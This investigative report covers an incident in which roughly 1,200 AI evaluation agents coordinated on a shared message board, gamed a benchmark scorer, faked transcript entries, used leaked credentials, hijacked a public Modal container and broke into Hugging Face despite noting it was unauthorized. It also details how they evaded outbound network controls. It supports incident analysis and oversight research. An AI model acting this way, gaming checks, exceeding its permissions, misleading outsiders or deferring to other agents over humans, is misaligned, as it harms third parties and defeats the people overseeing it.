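Hugging Face had logs from the Modal application, so its earlier times for events there are probably right. OpenAI lists only selected key events, and its VPN entry may record a later connection rather than the first. The two node counts are consistent, since OpenAI gives only a minimum.

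The start time of the break-in is less certain. Intelliway reports that the agents took control of nodes at 19:53, 4 hours and 53 minutes after their first foothold. That puts the foothold at 15:00, more than an hour before the first command in OpenAI's log. Intelliway also reports that an agent read a cluster token at 10:10 and tested what the token allowed. The file-reading flaw could have exposed that token, so the agent may not have needed to run code on the worker. If it did need to, OpenAI missed an earlier command.

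OpenAI is also inconsistent about how many clusters the agents controlled. It reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another, but elsewhere describes administrative and node-level access across several clusters. It may mean that the agents had full administrator rights in one cluster and less control over the rest, but according to Hatagale's account of Hugging Face's timeline, they had administrator rights in two.

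### How Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack

Hugging Face uses AI models to pick out the security alerts that matter. During the attack, several of its monitoring systems raised alerts, and the AI system connected them as signs of an attack. But it didn't rate the attack as serious enough to page the engineers on call, which delayed the company's response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI case studies.

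Noze says instead that nobody had put the alerts together during the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure supports ZenML's explanation, since it attributes the discovery to the correlation of these signals. If that is right, the monitoring worked, and the failure was in getting the result to a person.

The agents broke in on a Saturday and kept going until Monday afternoon, and the weekend timing probably slowed the response. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week". It hasn't said when the first alert came or when an engineer first saw one, so we can't tell how much a faster alert would have shortened the two-and-a-half-day attack.

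Once engineers were involved, they traced the entry point to the software that processed dataset settings, shut it down, and cut the agents' access to the internal network. The agents tried to get around the blocks on outgoing connections and installed a program that would restore their tools in each new environment. Their last commands ran at 13:37 on 13 July, and the final record came 37 minutes later.

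Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also had to replace credentials, because shutting down the dataset software did not cancel the keys that agents had already copied elsewhere.

### Why the investigators used GLM 5.2

To find out which keys the agents had, Hugging Face's staff needed to read thousands of commands, many of which the agents had compressed, scrambled and split into pieces. The staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code and looked much like an attacker's. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

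OpenAI had turned off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face didn't know that when it first disclosed the breach, and suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model without safeguards.

The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines. This avoided the providers' filters and kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

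GLM 5.2 helped Hugging Face work out how the agents had scrambled their data and find the key, which the agents had left in their logs. The model then decoded most of the hidden material. ZenML reports that this turned up about four times as many exposed secrets as a simple search had found. Hugging Face was also replacing other secrets as a precaution.

Hugging Face estimates that AI cut the analysis from days to hours. The refusals probably didn't prolong the attack, because staff obtained the agents' logs only while forcing the agents out, and the delay ZenML describes came from the missed page. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it, but didn't ask providers to remove their filters.

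## The Modal customer's application and accounts on other services

The logs that Hugging Face's staff decoded came from the Modal customer's container, which ran a CyberGym application. Agents also stored files in a user's account on another service, Organization 1. OpenAI has said that its agents accessed four outside accounts during the incident, but it has described only these two cases in any detail.

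### What Modal runs and what its customers run

Modal rents computing power to software developers. Its products include sandboxes, where customers can run code they don't trust, and customers depend on Modal to keep their sandboxes separate. According to InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026), the company's engineers rebuilt this service to support millions of sandboxes at once and create tens of thousands every second.

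An intruder who breaches one customer's program on Modal gets only what is in that customer's container and whatever the container can connect to, whereas breaching Modal's platform might give access to many customers' programs and data. If the container has an open internet connection, the intruder can still use it to attack someone else.

CyberGym needs somewhere to run an agent's submission against a vulnerable program and report the result. According to Modal, the customer's application was "designed to compile and execute code submitted by anyone on the internet", so the agents could start using it without stealing the customer's password.

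It's less clear whether the agents also needed a software flaw to take over the application. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the customer's code "had a vulnerability that was exploited", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The security company Anzenna writes that the customer's version of CyberGym let outsiders run arbitrary code, which the original does not. The customer may have meant the application to run only benchmark submissions, and the agents may have found a way to make it run any command. But Modal's description suggests that the application's whole purpose was to run strangers' code, and nobody has published the application's code.

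### From a shared key to a root shell

At 03:32 UTC on 9 July, an agent posted a CyberGym API key and what OpenAI calls a "full exploitation recipe" for the application on the message board. An API key is a credential that identifies one program to another. OpenAI doesn't explain why the agents needed a key for an endpoint that had no login. The key may have given access to the application's other functions.

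OpenAI dates the first code execution to 08:30. By 11:34, an agent could run commands as root, but it had to send the application a new job for each one. At 20:16, two agents had an interactive root shell, an open session in which they could run one command after another. They had also confirmed that they could relay traffic through it.

Hugging Face's logs show full control at 04:01, and the recipe is another reason to prefer Hugging Face's earlier times. Its replay begins with activity in the container an hour before the recipe appeared on the message board. An agent could have written the recipe without testing it, but full instructions more likely came from an agent that had already run something in the container.

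OpenAI attributes the takeover to one agent running on the internal research model. Other agents then benefited from it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that agents built shared tools for reaching the internet through the container.

The agents may have first accessed the application for help with their evaluation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said an agent accessed it while trying to complete the evaluation. Modal declined to comment on the link to CyberGym, but OpenAI confirmed the link in August.

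### Why the container was more useful than Artifactory

Artifactory gave the agents very limited internet access. They could load web pages but apparently couldn't submit forms or send data, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on material the agents left on public websites.

The agents found a slow way around this. They put fragments of code into web addresses, then had a public screenshot service open the resulting pages, which ran the code in the service's browser. They had to spread longer programs over many links, each containing a fragment and the address of the next link. The agents created almost a million of these links, mostly on one link-shortening site, and the investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from them.

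In the Modal container, agents could run a whole program directly, save its files and send data out. The traffic also left from Modal's network, where OpenAI's outbound controls did not apply. OpenAI lists several uses of the container as a relay:

- sending requests to other companies' services with exposed credentials
- forwarding traffic through short-lived tunnels
- returning results through text-sharing sites and similar services
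- publishing results on Hugging Face, where other agents could read them

On the morning of 12 July, agents used the container to start a scan of Hugging Face's datasets. Later that day, they downloaded the 731 MB CyberGym file to the container, but they still needed Artifactory to move the file to the sandboxes where they were taking the test.

The difference is clearest in how agents joined Hugging Face's VPN on 12 July. They had to install the VPN software in the container, enroll it with the stolen key and keep a connection open, which a service that only fetches pages can't do.

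The agents kept using their other routes. OpenAI dates their large-scale use of the screenshot service to 08:46 on 9 July, 16 minutes after its first recorded command on Modal. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the container was the agents' base "for the entire campaign", but that summary relies on logs from the container. Still, Hugging Face told the Swarm traces investigators that their 80,000 pieces of code duplicated material it already had, which suggests the Modal logs didn't leave out a large, separate part of the attack.

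### What Modal and its customer have said

Modal says its platform was not compromised. It says the agents ran their code inside the customer's own container and did not affect any other customer's programs. Modal allows customers to let the public access a sandbox without logging in, but says this is "never the default".

The company advises customers to require a login for anything they put on the public internet, limit which addresses can connect, and restrict outgoing connections to those the program needs. A login would probably have kept the agents out. Even without a login, tight limits on outgoing connections would have made it harder for the agents to use the container to attack Hugging Face, though they could still have run code in it.

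OpenAI and Hugging Face both accept Modal's account. Forlini reports that Hugging Face edited its timeline to clarify that Modal had not been hacked and that the agents had used an "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint". Their agreement is limited support for Modal's account, because OpenAI cites Modal's assurance and Hugging Face could see only part of what happened in the container. Modal has an interest in whether it is found to have been hacked, but it is also the company best placed to check.

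OpenAI's record doesn't contradict Modal. OpenAI reports root access inside the customer's container and doesn't mention any attempt to break out of it. Agents did break out of a container in OpenAI's own environment on 9 July, so they might have been able to try on Modal too. They had less reason to there, because the container already gave them the internet access they wanted.

The customer remains unnamed, and none of the news reports on the Modal breach quotes it. Jingxuan He, one of the university researchers behind CyberGym, said he didn't know who had set up the application, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. He said developers use several versions of CyberGym and that whoever deployed this one did so insecurely.

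Without a statement from the customer, we don't know what else was in the container, whether the agents copied or damaged any of it, or whether the customer noticed them. Modal's assurance about other customers doesn't cover these points.

### Four accounts on four services

On 28 July, OpenAI updated its first public statement to say that its models had found and used publicly exposed credentials on other services, including "four accounts on four services as part of the Hugging Face incident". It did not name the services.

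Agents used two of the four accounts in the attack on Hugging Face, one to relay traffic and stage files and the other to store data. They accessed the other two in a "read-only manner" and, according to OpenAI, did not use them to help compromise Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) summarized this as an agent breaking into four accounts. That wording is fair in that the agents had no permission, but it can make the four cases sound more alike than they were.

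In August, OpenAI described two outside parties, the Modal customer and the Organization 1 user, whose resources had helped the agents attack Hugging Face. They seem to match the first two accounts in the July update.

| Account in the July update | Likely match in the August report | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Used as a relay and to stage files | The CyberGym application on Modal | Whether agents used an exposed credential, and which one |
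| Used to store data | The Organization 1 account | The name of the service |
| Two accounts accessed read-only | None | The services, the owners and what the agents read |

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services, which supports the first match. But OpenAI was counting accounts that agents had accessed with exposed credentials, while Modal says the application was open to anyone. The CyberGym API key may explain this difference, though OpenAI hasn't said so. If someone had left the key exposed in public, OpenAI could have counted the application as an account even though its endpoint had no login.

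OpenAI's statement of 28 July is the only evidence about the two read-only accounts. The August report doesn't mention them, but this doesn't contradict the statement, because the relevant section covers only third parties whose credentials helped the agents attack Hugging Face. "Read-only" means only that the agents changed nothing, so they could still have read private material.

The July update also mentions "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", without giving a number, a date or a service. OpenAI was referring to services other than Hugging Face, so this doesn't cover the Hugging Face users' tokens that agents used in May. Three of the Swarm traces authors run a startup called Parse, and they learned in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI counted that episode.

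The count of four accounts leaves out services that the agents used without getting into anyone's account. OpenAI mentions text-sharing sites, screenshot services and other web tools, and says the agents did not compromise those platforms or any accounts on them. The link-shortening site probably belongs in this group. The agents left a lot of material there, and the links were still public more than two months after the attack. Some contained Hugging Face credentials, which Hugging Face says it had revoked in July.

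### The Organization 1 account

At 18:14 on 9 July, agents found a credential for an Organization 1 user's account in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Forty-five minutes later, they uploaded their first container image to the account. OpenAI says the agents did not have to breach Organization 1 to get the credential.

Until 13 July, agents used the account to store responses from online services, more credentials, and files for attacking Hugging Face and Artifactory. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent also added a tag to an existing image repository. A tag is a label that points to a particular version of an image. Adding a new one doesn't change what the existing tags point to, so people already using the repository's images should have kept getting the same ones.

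Artifactory could fetch images and packages from the account. Agents stored the false CyberGym image and the Ruby package for the 13 July attack there, so Artifactory brought their files into OpenAI's network.

Swarm traces reports that agents uploaded vulnerable images to Docker Hub, a public service for sharing container images. Docker Hub fits much of OpenAI's description of Organization 1, but OpenAI has not confirmed the match, and agents could have used more than one such service.

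OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected Organization 1's data or systems beyond this user's account. But some of the files the agents had put there were publicly accessible until OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove them after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone else had downloaded these files, or whether they included the ones with Hugging Face credentials.

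## How about 1,200 agents worked together

The agents used the message board in Artifactory to share the Hugging Face credentials they had found and the instructions for taking over the Modal application. The board is the best evidence of how they cooperated, because its messages were written during the attack and investigators could match most of them to the agents that wrote them. Agents divided up work there and made rules for shared files. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. The agents also wasted a lot of effort on wrong guesses.

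### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, visited OpenAI three times, for about two days each time. On the first visit, at the end of July, they received about 280 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In early August, a random check of messages suggested that the transcripts left out most of the agents behind the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity.

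For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for any agent that had accessed the main board. The search found 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators took another 100 random messages and identified the likely author of 99. Many transcripts have gaps, so METR estimates that it has a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The missing activity is probably too small to change the overall picture, but it could include individual events the investigators haven't seen.

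Three people could not read this much material, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, which the $400,000 in free credits paid for. It ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, including one for agents attacking Hugging Face and one for agents helping others without benefiting themselves. The investigators also read many messages and selected passages themselves.

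GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch it lying, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The model may also have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. This bias is less likely to affect the message counts below than the individual stories, because the counts come from matching fixed text patterns.

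OpenAI limited the investigation in other ways. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they could not test what would have changed its behavior. OpenAI allowed only thirty exact excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed details such as the size of their budgets. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected "judgment calls" during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

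### How the message board grew

An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board on 8 July. Its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit to get the flag. While looking for another way to pass, the agent found that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents were using the same store. At about 23:00 UTC, it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas.

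OpenAI says the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory was written at 16:01 that day. The two times probably refer to different steps by the same agent, since METR reports that PHASEONE10841 made its first test folders about seven hours before it wrote to anyone. By 17:00, other agents were already exchanging messages in another part of Artifactory. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about them, and far more agents eventually used its board.

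Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent reasoned. Agents didn't need an invitation, because anyone looking through that part of Artifactory could see the folder names.

Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, partly because it mainly attracted agents that were stuck and had longer to reason. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although these make up only 22% of the benchmark. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

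Within an hour, one agent suggested that agents could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark, without breaking into anything. Another agent later captured a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. According to METR, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task.

They could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject even a genuine solution if the transcript contained the agent's calculated flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its own calculated flag.

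### The agent that assigned work to hundreds

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a compressed file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor was poisoned too. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

The agents took three main approaches. Some tried to replace their target programs with versions easier to break into, others looked for ways to fake their transcripts, and a third group tried to interfere with the scorer. METR believes these projects made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face.

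The successor was the most important organizer before the Hugging Face attack, but most assignments came from other agents. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it, often through other agents that had passed on part of their own assignments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) overstates the successor's control when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss".

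Agents also built on each other's work without being told to. On the afternoon of 9 July, one agent posted code that added false text to the recorded result of a command. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had used such tricks. Early on 11 July, another agent found a way to hide the real result completely. About six hours later, a third agent could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

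### Addresses, mailboxes and files

Agents wrote their messages as folder names, usually in capitals with underscores between the words. They began each name with "zz" because the tool they used listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. A typical message included the sender, the recipient, the time and, at the end, a label to use in the reply.

METR sorted the entries from 7 to 13 July by type:

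| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as plans, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |

Its other published figure, about 63,000 messages, matches the first three rows and leaves out coordination and logs. At least 24,778 messages were addressed to or from a particular agent, which is probably a large undercount because agents used many different formats.

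Folder names are short, so an agent sending a file had to split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and put each piece in its own folder name. Other agents used scripts to put the pieces back together. The investigators could decode about three-quarters of the files they identified, mostly compressed archives and program code.

These fragments made the main list so long that reading it became slow. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked others to reply inside its folder. The idea then spread by imitation. In one case, an agent looked at a mailbox seven minutes after it was created and set up its own. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes.

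The board also served as a backup memory. Agents' containers sometimes reset, which erased their recent work and returned the agents to an earlier state, but their posts remained on the board. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Several agents often worked on the same files, so they needed a way to avoid undoing each other's changes. An agent could announce a "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, name an "owner" for a shared file or "VETO" a plan, but the system could not enforce any of this.

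One team worked together well while trying to replace a target program. The team had placed a modified copy in Artifactory's cache and made one agent, B, the only member allowed to change it. The copy then disappeared and B stopped answering. Another member, D, had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only B could make changes. D tested the backup, looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D uploaded its copy. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and posted that it was holding off on changes and monitoring the target.

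In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action, said it would go ahead unless someone objected, and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. No other agent could realistically read the message, consider it and reply in that time, but the agent took the silence as permission.

The agents were also poor at predicting resets, which they hoped would wipe the incriminating parts of their transcripts or load their modified targets. One agent noticed the interval between two waves of resets and concluded that another wave would follow after the same interval. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time.

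Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted a message as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. Since anyone could post under any name, an agent called CDA23 introduced digital signatures. It published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same sender. Nineteen agents had published keys by the end of the day, and they signed 429 messages.

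A signature showed that two messages had the same author, but couldn't prove who that author was. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Signing still outlasted the agents that started it. A later group rediscovered the board after 13 July and sent many more signed messages.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some experiments could destroy an agent's chance of passing. Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its container had crashed and restarted, and that its target had come back too. Other agents wanted to know whether they could trigger this deliberately, and one urged an agent with little budget left to try. The volunteer announced its plan but never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Ten minutes later, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

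Other agents tried to find out how the scorer worked. An agent's run normally ends when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scoring. One agent proposed leaving a "trip-wire", a script that would post a message to the board when the scorer read the flag. The script might interfere with scoring, and the agent that left it would no longer be running to benefit from the result. The agent that proposed the idea decided its own, more ambitious version was too risky and deleted it minutes before submitting, but several others went ahead with theirs.

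The successor then made the trip-wires a priority. It assigned agents to recruit volunteers, especially ones near the end of their budgets, and some recruiters pressed them hard. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would save "hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". As METR reconstructs the message, the recruiter also wanted it to submit a deliberately wrong flag instead of the calculated one. In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but concluded, "We'll honor." The investigators could not confirm that it followed through.

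Another agent agreed to end its run even though it had a very large budget left. In a different experiment, the test subject was allowed to shut down its own target only if it accepted "permadeath", because it would be unable to get the target back.

The agents used words like "sacrifice" and "permadeath", which can make the loss sound greater than it was. A volunteer gave up its remaining working time and its chance of a passing score. Many volunteers thought they had already lost that chance, but they could still have passed, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a calculated flag from any of them.

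The timing of the transcripts supports the claim that agents ran real risks. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told others to stop one of the transcript-faking experiments because all the volunteers had gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes. No more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

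The agents' cooperation produced modest results. On 11 July, after a dozen or more agents had suggested improvements or sent files, one trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their trip-wires more precisely. An agent working alone could not have learned it this way, because the message arrived after its run had ended and other agents had to receive it. But by 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and METR can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

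### How the board turned to Hugging Face

PHASEONE10841 first drew attention to Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, it noticed a restricted dataset there containing another AI model's attempts at CyberGym tasks, and it asked the board for credentials. An agent called 38148c took up the search and found the exposed tokens the next day. It was also responsible for the first file-reading attack on 11 July.

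Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions. A third stopped working on the scorer, sent an alert and set up a place on the board for Hugging Face work. Participation began to climb steeply around 06:00, and by noon hundreds of agents had switched to the attack, mainly hoping to learn more about the scorer.

By 16:00, when an agent called JAN183411 first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. JAN183411 and several others began to coordinate it, assigning agents to separate "lanes" of work. The successor that had organized much of the earlier research played only a small part. It asked agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets, and seemed to stop pursuing the matter when they found none.

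METR counts 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them, or at least 480, joined it. About 700 agents joined in total, so if both figures are right, roughly 170 to 220 of them had arrived later. Many of these later arrivals came from new groups that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, and these newcomers often joined the attack soon after finding the board.

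The remaining 500 or so agents that used the board did not take part. Some had probably finished before 11 July, so they didn't necessarily refuse. The total of 700 is broad because GPT-5.6 Sol counted any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as searching for exposed credentials. Some of these agents took part only briefly, and far fewer than 700 may have run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

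At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. They came from at least two groups with different start times. By early that morning, all 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone, including JAN183411.

METR doesn't know what stopped the agents. It thinks something outside them ended their runs, because so many stopped together and none seemed to expect to run out of budget at that moment. The investigators did not examine the ends of these transcripts. A deliberate response to the attack seems unlikely, since OpenAI says it detected the suspicious activity on 19 July. A technical failure or a routine shutdown would fit the evidence, but nothing published so far establishes the cause.

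Activity on the board fell sharply after that, more than a day before Hugging Face shut the agents out. But the attack continued without its main coordinators. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the remaining agents downloaded the four private code repositories almost a day after the mass exit. By then, CDA23, the agent that introduced signatures, was coordinating much of the work.

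## What the agents' recorded reasoning shows about their motives

The main evidence for why the agents attacked Hugging Face is their chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. METR studied this reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The July accounts of the incident had described an attempt to steal test answers.

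In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to obtain "test solutions" and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". According to Forlini, Hugging Face's July timeline gave much the same motive. This was a natural inference, since Hugging Face's staff had reconstructed the agents' commands and most of the private files the agents took were connected to the two benchmarks. But the commands alone could not show why the agents wanted the files.

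OpenAI gave two explanations for the agents' behavior in August. Its technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In the summary published the same day, OpenAI calls this "a primary driver" of the incident, but adds that, because of what they believed about the scorer, many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The second explanation is close to METR's.

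The two motives are hard to separate because the same file could serve both. A record of an earlier agent's attempt at a task might contain a working solution and might also show how the scorer judged that attempt.

### The check the agents were trying to pass

The agents could already calculate flags that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. They went on to attack another company "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI put it.

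Their mistake was reasonable. According to METR, the agents were told in the task instructions to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. They had also read about the published benchmark's second check, on how an agent got its flag, and could not easily find out that OpenAI had left it out. One agent posted on the board, "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents called the scorer they imagined "causal" because it would check what had led to the flag.

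Many agents with this belief had the right answer but no acceptable way of having reached it. For some tasks, no acceptable way existed. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's designers that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. An agent with such a task needed to know what the scorer would read and whether the scorer could be fooled.

A stolen solution would not have fixed this problem for most agents. OpenAI says most already had their calculated flag, which made them "poisoned" according to the board's reasoning. Even with a genuine solution, they would have needed a way around the scorer. A solution was still useful to agents that had avoided seeing their flag, so agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

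Some agents hoped for more than information because they thought the target programs or part of the scorer might run on Hugging Face's systems or be reachable from them. METR couldn't determine whether the agents had any good reason to think so.

METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions. Some agents may have submitted the calculated flag as a last resort and passed without knowing it.

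### Why 100 agents joined the attack

To compare motives, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new participants, roughly 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. At that time, agents could read files on Hugging Face's servers but could not yet run commands there. The AI readers tagged every reason for joining that they detected.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
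|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents had nearly four tags each on average, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two, so these counts don't show whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer. The AI readers also chose a primary motive for each agent. It concerned the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

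METR did not have time to inspect the tags in detail, and it warns that these two motives were often difficult to tell apart. The two groups would be equal if the AI readers had wrongly put 15 agents in the larger one instead of the smaller one. The finding that nearly all the agents had some interest in the scorer is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on ranking one motive above another. But it applies only to one hour, and about 700 agents joined the attack in total. Those that arrived later, when hundreds of others were already taking part, may have had different reasons.

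Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, which later ran the first command on a Hugging Face server, knew that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing. It thought other records might still be useful: "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." It also noted that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

Only 21 agents had the tag for helping peers, but the tag covers just their reasons for joining this attack. METR found that agents on the message board usually shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that keeping a vulnerability to itself might be unfair to others with their own deadlines. The same agent noted that its task didn't call for helping anyone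 and that the message board was risky.

In a passage OpenAI published, another agent noted how far it had moved from its assignment: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." The word OpenAI used in July, "hyperfocused," doesn't describe that agent well.

### What the agents knew about permission

One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, "Yet goal solution." METR and OpenAI published this reasoning four weeks after Forlini's article of 29 July, and it contradicts her statement that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

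METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. It found none that had concluded it was, and agents often stated that what they or others were doing was unintended. The sample is too small to show how many of the 700 agents ever considered the question, but these findings make it unlikely that the agents had generally mistaken Hugging Face for a practice target.

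Agents that knew the attack was out of scope rarely stopped. One acknowledged that it was "outside intended scope" and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR found a few exceptions. One agent recognized that another was uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided to stay out of it. A second agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but kept exploring with its stolen credentials.

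The agents also held back from sending an email. One of them found that the hijacked Modal container gave access to email credentials, and it considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information, so it asked for consent or a veto on the message board. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering outside the sandbox and advised it to get data only through Hugging Face itself. The first agent accepted the decision: "Clear VETO, do not email."

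Agent 38148c, which issued the veto, had found the exposed Hugging Face tokens and carried out the first file-reading attack. It objected to misleading a person by email but not to breaking into a company's servers. Other agents didn't keep to even that limit. One requested access to a dataset through Hugging Face using a stolen account, which it chose because the account looked well established and the request was therefore more likely to succeed.

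In the email case, the agent asked other agents for permission, not a human. Other agents also treated the board as an authority. After obtaining credentials for a cloud service, one agent reasoned that it was free to see what the credentials gave access to, because nobody on the board had announced a hold or prohibited using them outside Hugging Face. Another wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. According to OpenAI, a different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

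METR suggests that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. That could explain why some agents joined later, but it doesn't explain the actions of those that started the attack or those that had already written that the user's permission didn't cover Hugging Face.

Agents almost never thought of telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was happening, and none of them reported it. One had found evidence of what it called a "massive real HF security breach". It asked itself, "We can notify? No user," and decided to avoid using the secrets. Others thought that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. METR saw no agent look for a way, although many had internet access. One agent called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs, but it sent the request to the message board.

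### Altered records

Some agents altered small parts of their own records, affecting about 7% of the transcripts. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

The two August investigations reached different conclusions about whether the agents altered the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected those logs. METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and it believes a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents couldn't affect, but neither organization explains the difference. All the alterations METR found were obvious tests, though it can't rule out better-hidden alterations.

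Both investigations found little reasoning by the agents about deceiving human reviewers. The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted outsiders. For example, one agent gave its malicious code change at Hugging Face a harmless description.

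### How far to trust the reasoning

A model's stated reason for an action may not be what caused it. A model could leave out its real reason or give a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway.

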